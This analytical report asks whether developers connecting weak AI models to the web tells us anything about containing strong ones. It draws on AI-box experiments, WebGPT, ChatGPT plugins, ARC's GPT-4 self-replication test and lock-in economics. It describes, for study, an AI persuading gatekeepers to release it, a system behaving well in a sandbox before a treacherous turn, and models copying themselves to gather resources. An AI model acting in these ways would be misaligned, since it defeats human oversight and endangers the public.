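# Whether connecting weak AI models tests predictions about containing strong ones

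## The prediction that advanced AI would be kept isolated

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence inside a closed environment, so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel that people watch. In the usual picture, the system sits on a computer with no network link and exchanges text with a few gatekeepers, who decide whether to act on its answers and whether to let it out. Writers on AI risk argued about the idea for about two decades. Some people expected developers of advanced AI to take such precautions by default. Others expected developers to connect their systems to the internet because doing so would be profitable, or thought that a sufficiently capable system would get out of any box.

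From late 2021, developers gave language models live web access, then tools and the use of people's accounts, and many observers considered the argument settled. The usual reply is that those models could do little harm, so connecting them was reasonable and does not show what developers would do with a dangerous one. The dispute therefore depends on which models are meant. In this report, a model is weak if its developer, when deciding to connect it, had reason to think it could not cause severe harm even if connected. A model is strong if, once connected, it could cause severe harm through misuse or by acting against its instructions. Connection means giving a model live internet access, tools, code execution or the use of real accounts. Containment means any limit on what a model can reach or who can reach it, with the sealed box as the extreme case.

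### Three claims about boxing

People who argue about boxing AI often conflate three claims: that developers will try to contain advanced AI, that commercial and competitive pressure will stop them from trying, and that containment will fail even if they try. The third claim is compatible with either of the first two and needs a different kind of evidence. A list of the models that developers connected to the internet cannot show whether an isolated model would have stayed contained.

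Most of the early texts are about whether isolation would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, opened his 2002 web page on the "AI-box experiment" with an imagined exchange. One speaker proposes sealing the AI in hardware that lets it communicate only with its original programmers until they are sure it is safe. The other answers that a mind faster and better than a human one would persuade them to let it out. To make the point, Yudkowsky played the AI in two private text chats, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Each session had to last at least two hours, and he would pay $10 if he failed in the first and $20 if he failed in the second. Under the protocol he wrote afterwards, the AI player may not offer real bribes and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. Neither player may reveal what was said.

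According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Yudkowsky ran five such trials and Justin Corwin ran another 26, and the AI player got out in many of them but not all. Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right because the conversations are secret, he chose to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine giving in, and little was at stake. At most, the trials support the conclusion that some people who feel certain they would keep an AI contained will release it after a long talk with another person.

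A better argument for the same conclusion does not depend on the AI being persuasive. A system that has no effect on the world is safe but useless. Suppose that it may talk to only one person, Alice, and that its owners want new technology from it. Alice must then carry out steps she does not fully understand, so the system is in effect acting through her. The example comes from *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had argued similarly years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a powerful system without human values is frightening even if it "only wants to answer questions".

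In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford, published a long academic paper on controlling an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. They found physical isolation insufficient and most other methods of control doubtful. They still recommended that developers use physical controls in every case, and they saw reasons to think an oracle safer than an AI free to act. But recommending physical controls is different from expecting companies to use them.

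The forecast that developers would not try to confine advanced AI rested on economic reasoning. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued against a mild form of confinement, in which a "tool AI" works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, as a route planner does. An "agent AI" carries out the action as well. Gwern's main commercial argument is that human overseers slow the system down. If an overseer accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, improving the machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h* (computer scientists call this Amdahl's law). A trading program whose overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore never become more than twice as fast. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern added that agents would be more intelligent, because a program that can choose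 which data to fetch and which outside software to use will learn and reason better than one that cannot. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but argued that the pressure to adopt them would never go away.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) contains the clearest early distinction between an AI that escapes and one that its owners release on purpose, treating them as two routes to the same danger. Owners might release a system for profit or under competitive pressure, out of moral concern for it, in desperation, or because they had come to believe it was safe. Sotala expected the cost of a malfunction to deter large established firms, but thought start-ups would take the gamble. He also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as a sign that some companies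 will accept large risks from automated systems if the potential profit is large enough. Importantly for interpreting the later record, he noted that AI researchers in 2016 used no confinement and that many of their systems were online. He thought this was reasonable because nobody believed those systems were anywhere near general intelligence, and he hoped that safeguards would be introduced when that changed.

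*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story that fits neither forecast neatly. Its imagined researchers test a new system in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and it behaves well there. Years of experience with driverless vehicles and military robots have convinced everyone that smarter machines are safer. The researchers let the system out, as much because they sincerely believe it is safe as because industry has invested too much to pull back. It then turns on them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", in which a system's good behaviour while weak does not predict its behaviour once strong. A developer that isolated a strong model for some months and then released it would be acting as Bostrom described.

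The optimistic forecast is the hardest of the three to trace to anyone. Yudkowsky attributed the case for sealed hardware to an invented speaker, "Person1". The page on If Anyone Builds It attributes to unnamed "skeptics" of fifteen years earlier the view that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. The closest to a signed statement is a passage Gwern quotes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argued in the early 2010s that nearly all software separates calculating the best action from executing it, so programmers can leave out the second step. He wrote that a tool of this kind with general intelligence "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". But he was predicting how AI would be designed, not that it would be isolated. His own example was Google Maps, which is not kept isolated, and he explicitly said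 that such a tool would not be "trapped". The prediction that the early record supposedly refuted is thus known mostly from its opponents' paraphrases, which do not specify how capable a system its holders had in mind.

### What developers did from 2021 to 2023

The first well-documented case is a research prototype at OpenAI. Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. The model had live access to the web during both training and use, but it could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search service and follow existing links.

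The team warned that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce the trick if the model stumbled on it. They judged the actual risk "very low", partly because the model could not use forms and partly because it seemed far too weak to find a way round its limits. Citing Bostrom's book, they added that much more capable models might be much more dangerous, and that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, "even at train time". This rule was not binding, but it strongly suggests that the team had considered isolation when they decided to connect this early model.

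Forum readers argued over whether WebGPT's access to the web counted as letting an AI out. One noted that fetching a web page is supposed to change nothing on the site, but that on many real sites a fetch can log a user out or delete a file. Yudkowsky's 2002 protocol had given almost the same channel, an "input-only" link able to send arbitrary fetch commands, as an example of one that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. WebGPT's link was narrower, and the OpenAI team asked what this particular model could do with it, whereas Yudkowsky was asking what a mind beyond the human level could do with such a channel.

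Consumer products followed in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chat assistant built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. The assistant composed answers from live search results. On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins that let its chatbot fetch current information, run computations and use other companies' services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) gave user demand as one reason for them, and presented the gradual rollout as a way to study safety problems in real use. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the browsing plugin grew directly out of the earlier prototype. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* was more pessimistic. It observed that language models had at first been confined to text, so a person had to act before their output had any effect, but that they could now run code and work with services such as Gmail and Salesforce.

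Fifteen months separated a research browser that could only read from a product that could act in outside services. It is doubtful that OpenAI raised the burden of proof to match. Iqbal's *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins* found only modest restrictions on third-party plugins and "a frail review process". Its concerns were mostly security and privacy, which are very different from a model escaping, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that developers had been carefully matching access to risk.

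Pessimists took the whole sequence as confirmation. The retrospective page at If Anyone Builds It answers the question of whether developers will keep AI in a box with "They won't", followed by "It wouldn't work if they did". It says the idea that laboratories might try now seems "rather quaint", since an AI that reads email and browses the web earns more money, and a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one. A companion page, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, similarly says that companies are moving towards agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, because it makes business sense and users want it.

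This is a persuasive account of incentives, but the claim that a prediction came true needs qualifying. Yudkowsky's 2002 page is about whether a gatekeeper could resist letting an AI out, and it does not predict what companies would do. Gwern and Sotala have a better claim to foresight, though both attached conditions about risk. The retrospective page also errs in the developers' favour by describing AIs as having no internet access during training, which was not true of *WebGPT*.

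Another objection, raised on forums where safety researchers and their critics meet, was that hardly anyone had ever campaigned for boxing. On this account, the pessimists spent years explaining that no box could hold a superintelligence, the wider field concluded that boxing was pointless, and the pessimists were then dismayed when companies did not try it. If they had pressed for isolation as a partial measure, Bing's assistant and the plugins might have come a year or two later, or not at all, though nobody can know. Others disputed this history. They recalled that people agreed only that a box would not hold for long as capabilities grew, and never settled whether to use one anyway to gain some months or years. Some had argued for keeping models off the web when the OpenAI prototype appeared. Another participant thought that companies would have resisted isolation in any case because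 it makes their models less capable.

The objection goes a little too far, because Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had recommended physical controls for every project. But an academic recommendation is much weaker than a campaign, and *WebGPT* credits two alignment researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in its acknowledgements with suggesting the project. If so few people were asking for isolation, its absence is poor evidence that commercial pressure defeats attempts at it, because there was hardly any attempt. The episode also suggests that the claims affect one another in practice, because developers who accept that containment must fail have less reason to try it.

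### Four forms of containment

The sealed box of 2002 combined several restrictions that developers can impose separately. They can isolate a model from the live internet during training and testing. They can limit what their own staff may do with the model and which company systems it may access. They can release it to a few chosen customers or to none. They can also withhold some tools or kinds of answers from customers who have the model.

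An AI system can be restricted in some ways but not others. OpenAI did not isolate its prototype during training. It relied on tight limits on the prototype's functions and suggested limiting access as a further way to control how people used it. With the plugins, OpenAI greatly loosened the limits on functions but still admitted customers in stages. Whether either system was "in the box" therefore depends on which kind of restriction is meant.

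The forms of isolation also guard against different risks. Limits on customers reduce misuse, but they don't stop a model from acting against its instructions inside the developer's own network. Isolation in testing and limits on internal use address that risk. Commercial pressure also affects each form differently. A developer that turns customers away or removes functions loses revenue immediately. Isolation during training doesn't directly reduce sales, but it takes engineering effort and, if Gwern was right about how systems learn, may make the model less capable. A company under heavy competition might therefore isolate its test environments strictly but put few limits on its products, or restrict its customers severely while its own engineers connect the same model to all their systems.

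## How much the connection of low-risk models can show

The usual reply is that a developer that connects a harmless model has not faced the choice the dispute was about. The WebGPT team's reasons already included the core of this reply, and OpenAI repeated them when it announced the prototype in December 2021. OpenAI wrote that, judging from its experience with GPT-3, the model was not "anywhere near capable enough" to exploit its web access dangerously, and that the company was working on internal safeguards.

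Critics of the project largely agreed with this view of the model. In a 2022 forum debate, one of the harshest critics described the work as reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the internet and called that about the worst direction AI research could take, but said that connecting GPT-3 was not risky at its level of capability. A researcher who had talked with the WebGPT team early on answered that the case for danger had seemed very weak, and that the project would probably not have happened if the arguments against it had been better. The reply depends on a similar claim about what the same people would have done with a more dangerous model. But the researcher limited the claim to this project, whose team was unusually open to such arguments, and feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them.

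Jacob Hilton, one of the leaders of the WebGPT project, gave a fuller defence in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that connecting models early reveals problems "while the stakes are still low" and gives an organisation practice in judging such risks. He also argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only heavy restrictions would make much difference, and these would hinder research too much to be worthwhile.

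These two arguments lead to very different expectations about strong models. A developer that connects a model because it is weak no longer has that reason once the model is strong. But if the developer connects it because effective restrictions are too burdensome, it has, if anything, a better reason later, since on Hilton's account the restrictions must become tighter as models improve. The forum critic objected to this part of the defence and said OpenAI ought to accept the burden. The researcher who had talked with the team thought isolation wasn't worthwhile at any level, because an AI able to do harm with internet access could very probably do it without. The researcher also thought it was better to give less intelligent models more freedom than to lock up more intelligent ones. A lack of isolation therefore does not by itself show a lack of caution, since someone with this view may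 take risk very seriously and think the cautious choice is not to build the model at all.

In February 2023 OpenAI applied the reply to the company as a whole. Its statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Planning for AGI and beyond*, defined AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued for releasing a series of ever more powerful systems so that society could adapt gradually. OpenAI wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to AGI, and that its decisions would need more caution than many users would like. It said that if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

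Together, these statements make a strong case that Bing's assistant and the ChatGPT plugins are at most weak evidence against the view that developers are careful. A careful developer releases models while they can do little harm, learns from the results, and changes course when the danger grows, so we would expect such a developer to release products like these.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum essay, makes a similar argument about the technology, holding that the limits of today's language models need not be the limits of AGI. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* accepts a milder version, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The argument is weaker when applied to companies. A future model may work quite differently from GPT-3, but the company that decides whether to connect it may have many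 of the same managers, investors and competitors. How the company behaved in easy cases is therefore some evidence of how it will behave in hard ones.

### A worked example

There are three rival explanations. Under the risk-sensitive hypothesis, developers connect models when they judge the risk low and contain them when they judge it high. Under the commercial-pressure hypothesis, developers connect whatever is profitable to connect, largely regardless of risk. Under the lock-in hypothesis, developers would prefer to contain strong models, but integration built around weak ones makes this too costly.

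The value of an observation for choosing between two hypotheses depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one than under the other. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds one held beforehand by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability under commercial pressure ÷ probability under risk sensitivity)

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between commercial pressure and risk sensitivity, leaving lock-in aside for now. A developer under commercial pressure would connect a weak model with probability 0.98, and a risk-sensitive developer would do so with probability 0.90. If the observer sees a developer connect a weak model, the odds become 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.09 to 1, so the probability of commercial pressure rises from 50% to only 52%.

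Now suppose a developer rates a model dangerous and releases it connected anyway. If this has probability 0.9 under commercial pressure and 0.3 under risk sensitivity, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds in favor of commercial pressure rise to about 3.27 to 1, a probability of about 77%.

The difference arises because both kinds of developer have a reason to connect a weak model: it can make money, which matters to a developer under commercial pressure, and it carries little risk, which matters to a risk-sensitive one. The two are expected to act differently only when a connection is both profitable and dangerous. Keeping the model disconnected in such a case would count in the developers' favour. On the same figures, that outcome has probability 0.1 under commercial pressure and 0.7 under risk sensitivity, so observing it would lower the probability of commercial pressure from 52% to about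 13%.

Counting more early cases adds little evidence. About thirteen connections of weak models would provide as much evidence as one connected release of a dangerous model, but only if they were independent. Microsoft's assistant and OpenAI's plugins were far from independent, since both used OpenAI models, they appeared within weeks of each other, and the companies were close partners. Anyone who knew of the first should have expected something like the second, whichever hypothesis was true.

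Two of the probabilities are especially open to dispute. Someone who thinks OpenAI had good reason to worry in early 2023 might say that a risk-sensitive developer would have connected its models with probability 0.6 instead of 0.90. The early record would then raise the probability of commercial pressure from 50% to 62%. The figure of 0.3 depends on how the developer releases the dangerous model. A risk-sensitive developer might release one to a few chosen customers with safeguards that it trusts. If the safeguards were good enough to raise 0.3 to 0.7, the second observation would raise the probability of commercial pressure only from 52% to 58%. Knowing that a dangerous model was on sale would then tell us little unless we also knew who could use it and what it could reach.

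Adding lock-in makes the problem harder. The table starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third, and its figures are again illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Probability of connecting a weak model | Probability of connecting a model rated dangerous | Probability of the hypothesis after both observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | 0.98 | 0.90 | 46% |
| Risk sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.30 | 14% |
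| Lock-in | 0.95 | 0.80 | 40% |

The connected release of a dangerous model is strong evidence against risk sensitivity, but it barely helps distinguish commercial pressure from lock-in, because both predict it. Telling them apart requires evidence from before the release. If lock-in affected the developer, there should be signs that it tried to contain the model but gave up because containment would have hurt existing products or customers. It should also be more willing to contain a new kind of model that nobody has built on yet. A developer that simply follows profit should show neither pattern.

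### Whether developers checked first

So far the example has used only outcomes, but how a developer reached its decision is also evidence. Two companies may connect the same harmless model, one after asking what it could do and the other without checking. The second company was lucky, and its conduct is a worse sign for the future. If developers routinely connected models without checking them, the early record would be evidence against risk sensitivity after all, even if every model was weak.

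OpenAI's team discussed the danger of its browsing prototype and published its reasons for going ahead, which is more than some other teams did. A forum commenter who compared several papers on connected models complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had given a model internet access without mentioning the security risks, though that team may have considered them and thought the answer too obvious to print. But OpenAI's reasons were a judgement based on experience with GPT-3. *WebGPT* mentions that "tripwire tests", meant to catch a model exploiting its access, could help as models became more capable.

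OpenAI went further with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, describes a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The conclusion was that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so on its own. Without safety measures, however, GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models, and it continued a trend towards making some steps of a cyberattack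 cheaper.

Some forum readers thought the test was reckless. ARC had looked for dangerous behaviour partly by giving GPT-4 a way to contact workers on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. One reader compared this to releasing a new strain of Ebola in an airport to see whether it would spread, instead of testing it in a sealed laboratory. This reader thought GPT-4 was probably harmless, but that the test set a terrible precedent because running it on a later model might be fatal.

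Defenders answered that an ARC employee passed on every message and would have stopped a harmful one. They also said that thousands of people, including staff at OpenAI and at customers such as Microsoft, had used GPT-4 before ARC received access, and that OpenAI already planned to release it to the public within weeks. They argued that users would then build similar programs with much less supervision, and that ARC's test was the most cautious thing anyone had done with the model.

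This is a good defence of ARC, but it makes the test weaker evidence about OpenAI. We learn most about a developer's motives from a check whose result can change the developer's decision. OpenAI had already planned the release and given the model to some customers. One defender believed, plausibly, that OpenAI would have held the model back if ARC had found something extremely dangerous, but OpenAI had not said in advance what result would stop the release. Weeks earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it had written that public standards for deciding when a model is safe to release were important, and that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. ARC's evaluation partly met the second aim, but the aim of having public standards remained unmet.

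The test still deserves some weight. Customers had not asked whether GPT-4 could copy itself onto other servers, and a company interested only in sales could have ignored the question. If a risk-sensitive developer was twice as likely as a commercially driven one to invite such a test, the 52% from the worked example would fall to 35%, a much larger change than the connection itself produced. A sceptic could answer that any company would invite outside testers for the good publicity, in which case the figure would hardly change. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell which is right, because the result did not force the company to choose between caution and sales.

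Developers could also all check honestly and still leave the world badly protected. A participant in one forum debate noted that the people who go ahead with dangerous research may be those least able to see the danger, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a safe one, and each connects its model only if it believes the model is safe. The chance that at least one connects a dangerous model is then 41%, even though all five have good intentions and are risk-sensitive in the sense defined above.

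### Naming the dangerous model in advance

The reply is also hard to refute, because its defenders can call every connected model weak. They can say that GPT-3 was too weak to matter, and then say the same of GPT-4. If OpenAI connects GPT-4's successor, they can argue that it must have been weak too, since a careful developer would not otherwise have connected it. On these terms, no observation could count against developers. One forum commenter mocked the position by likening it to the claim that true communism has never been tried.

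OpenAI's 2023 statement was open to this objection because OpenAI promised more caution as systems approached AGI without saying which system would trigger a change or what the company would then stop doing. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in an essay that RealClearBooks excerpted, *OpenAI's 'Planning For AGI And Beyond' (2023)*. He compared the statement to a polished one he had invented for the oil company ExxonMobil, and complained that OpenAI had deferred any change to "some indefinite point" of its own choosing. A reader of Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* made a similar comparison to the tobacco company Philip Morris, which talks of a "smoke-free future", though another reader thought this overstated.

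Part of this criticism is unfair. OpenAI explained that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience. A company that does not know which abilities will be dangerous cannot yet set an exact threshold. But if its promise has no threshold, outsiders cannot tell an honest company from one that will always find a reason to wait. In the worked example, too, if OpenAI would make the same promise under either hypothesis, reading it should hardly change anyone's odds.

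Later statements were more specific in some respects. In December 2023 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a formal policy for tracking catastrophic risks, repeated that the company was becoming "even more careful" as its systems came closer to AGI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* named a recognisable condition, the approach of systems capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that can build better versions of itself), but tied it only to a decision about whether the whole field should slow down. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which specifies an action but leaves the company to decide when it is needed.

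A checkable statement must describe a kind of model that people can recognise before anything goes wrong and a kind of access that they can look for. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) comes close. The company hoped to train AI systems to take over most alignment research, which studies how to make AI follow human intentions, and it wrote that such systems "don't need unrestricted access to the internet". Outsiders can recognise a model that does alignment research, and they can in principle find out whether its developer gave it open access to the web. If developers gave such models open access, either the claim about need was wrong or the developers had a reason other than need.

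The sentence is an especially useful test because it concerns models that might really be dangerous. The same post conceded that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critical response, said that restricting powerful research tools to alignment work would take considerable security and operational skill. Unless companies explicitly planned to do so, it said, product incentives would probably push them to use the tools to speed up everything. The two texts suggest different futures, and readers can compare both with what developers later did.

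Even this example is limited, because OpenAI described what the models would need and did not promise to withhold anything. A model without "unrestricted" access could also still have a lot of access. The post named future versions of WebGPT as a possible basis for research assistants, and WebGPT itself used the web through a restricted browser. Forum readers disagreed about whether the passage described containment at all. One read it as a plan to limit what the models could affect in the world, while another thought it was about keeping a model offline during training to make the finished system easier to trust.

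Hilton saw a different kind of line, a clear boundary between training a model to answer questions with the help of the web and training it on tasks that require real effects in the world, such as changing something on a website. He wrote that researchers should think carefully before crossing it. Because the line is defined by what the model is trained to do, people can apply it without agreeing on how intelligent the model is. But he asked only for careful thought, and an outsider cannot easily check whether a company has given it.

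The best way to avoid this problem is to use the developer's own rating, made in writing before it decides on release. Once a company has stated that a model has reached a danger threshold, a level of capability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards, its defenders can no longer explain the release by saying that the model was weak. A determined developer could still get around this method by avoiding the rating or moving the threshold, but the method at least prevents people from classifying models as weak or strong after seeing which ones were connected.

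### Evidence and cause

The forum critic who accepted that a browsing GPT-3 was harmless still opposed the project, expecting most of its effect to come from encouraging other researchers to train language models to act on the web. The researcher who had talked with the team thought that products and larger models did far more to speed up the field, but granted that the critic's argument was the best one against the work. Someone else pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a model with search access six months earlier, which suggested that OpenAI was following a trend more than starting one.

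Hilton also argued from consequences. He expected that connecting models early would teach researchers about failures while the failures did little harm, and would set good precedents for assessing risk. He considered the worry that bad precedents could do harm later, when models could cause serious damage but could not yet break out of a closed test environment. He did not find this worry persuasive at the time, though he asked to hear a better argument for it. All these people were arguing about what connecting weak models would cause, which is a separate question from OpenAI's motives.

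Connecting a weak model might even help to produce a strong one. In another forum exchange, one participant argued that an AI that would be dangerous with outside access should count as dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous with no match near it. The other answered that dynamite does not become more explosive by touching its surroundings. A learning system, however, may acquire abilities through many contacts with the outside world during training that it would not have gained in isolation. If so, a developer that connects a weak model during training is partly determining what its successors will be able to do. This argument is speculative, but if it is right, a connection that was safe when the developer made it could add to a later danger.

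The early connections can matter even if they prove little. A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should change someone's opinion about a hypothesis, not how far the event changed the world. Suppose a town allows houses on a river bank during a dry decade, when nobody expects floods. The permits are poor evidence of how the council would respond to a flood warning, because a careless council and a careful one might both have granted them. But once families live there, clearing the bank costs far more than leaving it empty would have.

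The lock-in hypothesis is the same claim about AI. It depends on path dependence, in which earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. A developer could have sincerely intended in 2023 to contain dangerous models, then found a few years later that its customers' products and its own engineers' work relied on open access. Its early connections would then be poor evidence of what it had intended and part of the reason it did something else.

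## How early integration could raise the cost of later containment

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his machine because its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these machines. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and some had a more sensible keyboard. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

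David's explanation had three parts. First, typists' skills had to match the machines, so employers wanted the layout that most typists knew. Second, each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout cheaper for everyone else to use. Third, touch typists could not easily learn another layout, but manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

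A developer may be able to switch off a model's tools with little engineering work, but customers who have built products around those tools cannot adjust as quickly. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists what can tie an organisation to a supplier once AI agents write its software, including proprietary interfaces, reorganised working methods, acquired skills and complementary tools. These ties can also outlast any particular model. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the economic literature, points out that a railway gauge outlasts every piece of equipment that uses it. Similarly, a developer might replace its model several times a year, but each new model would still have to fit products designed for a connected one.

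In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described a "dilemma of control". Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

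AI only partly fits this description, because in 2021, before any of the consumer products existed, the WebGPT team described the danger of connecting much stronger models. Nobody knew when such models would arrive, but developers could still have prepared to restrict them, and Collingridge recommended this kind of preparation. According to Genus and Stirling, his remedies included keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. An AI company could follow this advice by designing a product that still works, with fewer functions, if its model loses web access.

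### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He considered two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. He concluded that chance events can lock an economy into one of them, even the inferior one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse the result.

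In the model, adopters arrive one at a time and each makes a single choice between A and B. Let A be isolated use of AI and B connected use. Suppose that an adopter prefers isolated use by a margin of 10, and that either option becomes more valuable by 0.5 for each earlier adopter who chose it:

value of isolated use = 10 + 0.5 × (earlier isolated adopters)

value of connected use = 0.5 × (earlier connected adopters)

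Connected use is worth more once 0.5 times its lead exceeds 10, which requires a lead of more than 20 adopters. If 21 people have connected and nobody has chosen isolation, the next adopter compares 10.5 with 10 and connects. This adopter would still prefer isolation if the lead didn't matter, but connecting raises the lead to 22 and gives the next adopter a stronger reason to connect.

Arthur's full model also includes adopters who naturally prefer B. The two kinds arrive in random order, so the lead drifts up and down until it is so large that even adopters who prefer the trailing option choose the leading one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix that reworks the mathematics, calls this threshold "a point of no return".

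The AI case depends less on luck. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents an earlier version of the model and describes what Arthur considered the most common real case. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to the technology. In the example, the first 21 adopters might all have weak models and good reasons to connect them. The 22nd has a strong model and would prefer to isolate it, but connects it anyway.

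In the model, delay also makes intervention more expensive, because changing the next decision takes a larger reward as connected use extends its lead. A reward of just over 0.5 for choosing isolation is enough when connected use leads by 21, but the reward has to exceed 40 when it leads by 100. Arthur therefore expected small subsidies to have no effect after lock-in, while a large enough one could shift the whole market to the other option.

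But lock-in lasts only while the lead of connected use is large enough relative to adopters' preference for isolation. If models became so dangerous that adopters preferred isolation by 60 instead of 10, connected use would need a lead of more than 120, so a lead of 100 would no longer be enough. Whether early integration prevents later containment therefore depends on whether the benefits of integration grow faster than adopters' concern about the danger.

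Arthur's model fits AI only loosely in several other ways. It assumes very many adopters who each choose once, but only a few companies develop the strongest AI models, and they can decide again with every release. Customers and software firms are more like his adopters. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, whereas AI developers do both and could pay customers to accept restrictions. The gains from adoption keep growing in his model, but he noted that both technologies may survive if the gains level off. Isolated and connected AI models might coexist in this way. Arthur's adopters also consider only their own payoffs, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who had no part in the choice.

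Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's idea to the people who use AI. Each person may find it sensible to delegate work to AI and accept the results, but when many do so, they can end up in a prisoner's dilemma that lowers the standard of knowledge for everyone. Hila argues that better communication and institutional rules can reduce the problem. The argument is theoretical and concerns delegating and checking work, so it makes a collective trap more plausible but doesn't show how hard it would be to disconnect a model.

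### A rule for when to contain

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a short guide to the literature, states the general condition for staying put: people have no reason to leave an old technology by themselves unless the gain from the new one exceeds the switching cost. For an AI developer deciding whether to contain a model, a simple version is:

contain if *p* × *L* > *V* + *S*

Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the probability of serious harm that containment would prevent, and *L* is the loss the developer itself would suffer from that harm. *V* is the value of the connection the developer gives up. *S* is the switching cost, which covers undoing existing arrangements, such as rebuilding products and compensating customers. It does not include *V*.

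Suppose *L* is 100, *V* is 2, and nobody has yet built anything on the connection, so *S* is 0. Containment is then worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. If integration later raises *S* to 8, containment is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%. A developer that puts the risk at 5% would contain the model when *S* is 0 but connect it when *S* is 8, even though its estimate of the danger and its concern about it haven't changed.

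Lock-in affects the decision only between 2% and 10%. Below 2% the developer would connect the model anyway, and above 10% it contains the model despite the cost. A developer could therefore contain an extremely dangerous model even with a good deal of lock-in, so doing so shows only that the switching cost was not high enough to prevent containment in that case.

The time horizon also matters, because a developer pays the switching cost once but may benefit from containment for years. If *p*, *L* and *V* are yearly figures and the danger will last four years, the switching cost of 8 comes to 2 a year, and the threshold falls from 10% to 4%. A company that looks only at the next quarter's results will be more locked in than one that plans further ahead, even if both have the same customers and products.

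Harm to outsiders creates a gap between what is best for the developer and what is best for everyone. Suppose the total loss would be 1,000, of which only 100 falls on the developer, and containment costs the developer 10 and its customers 20. Counting everyone's costs and losses, containment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 3%, but the developer will not choose it until the risk exceeds 10%. Legal liability could narrow the gap. If courts made the developer bear half the total loss, *L* would rise to 500 and the developer's threshold would fall to 2%. That is slightly too low, because the developer would still be ignoring its customers' costs.

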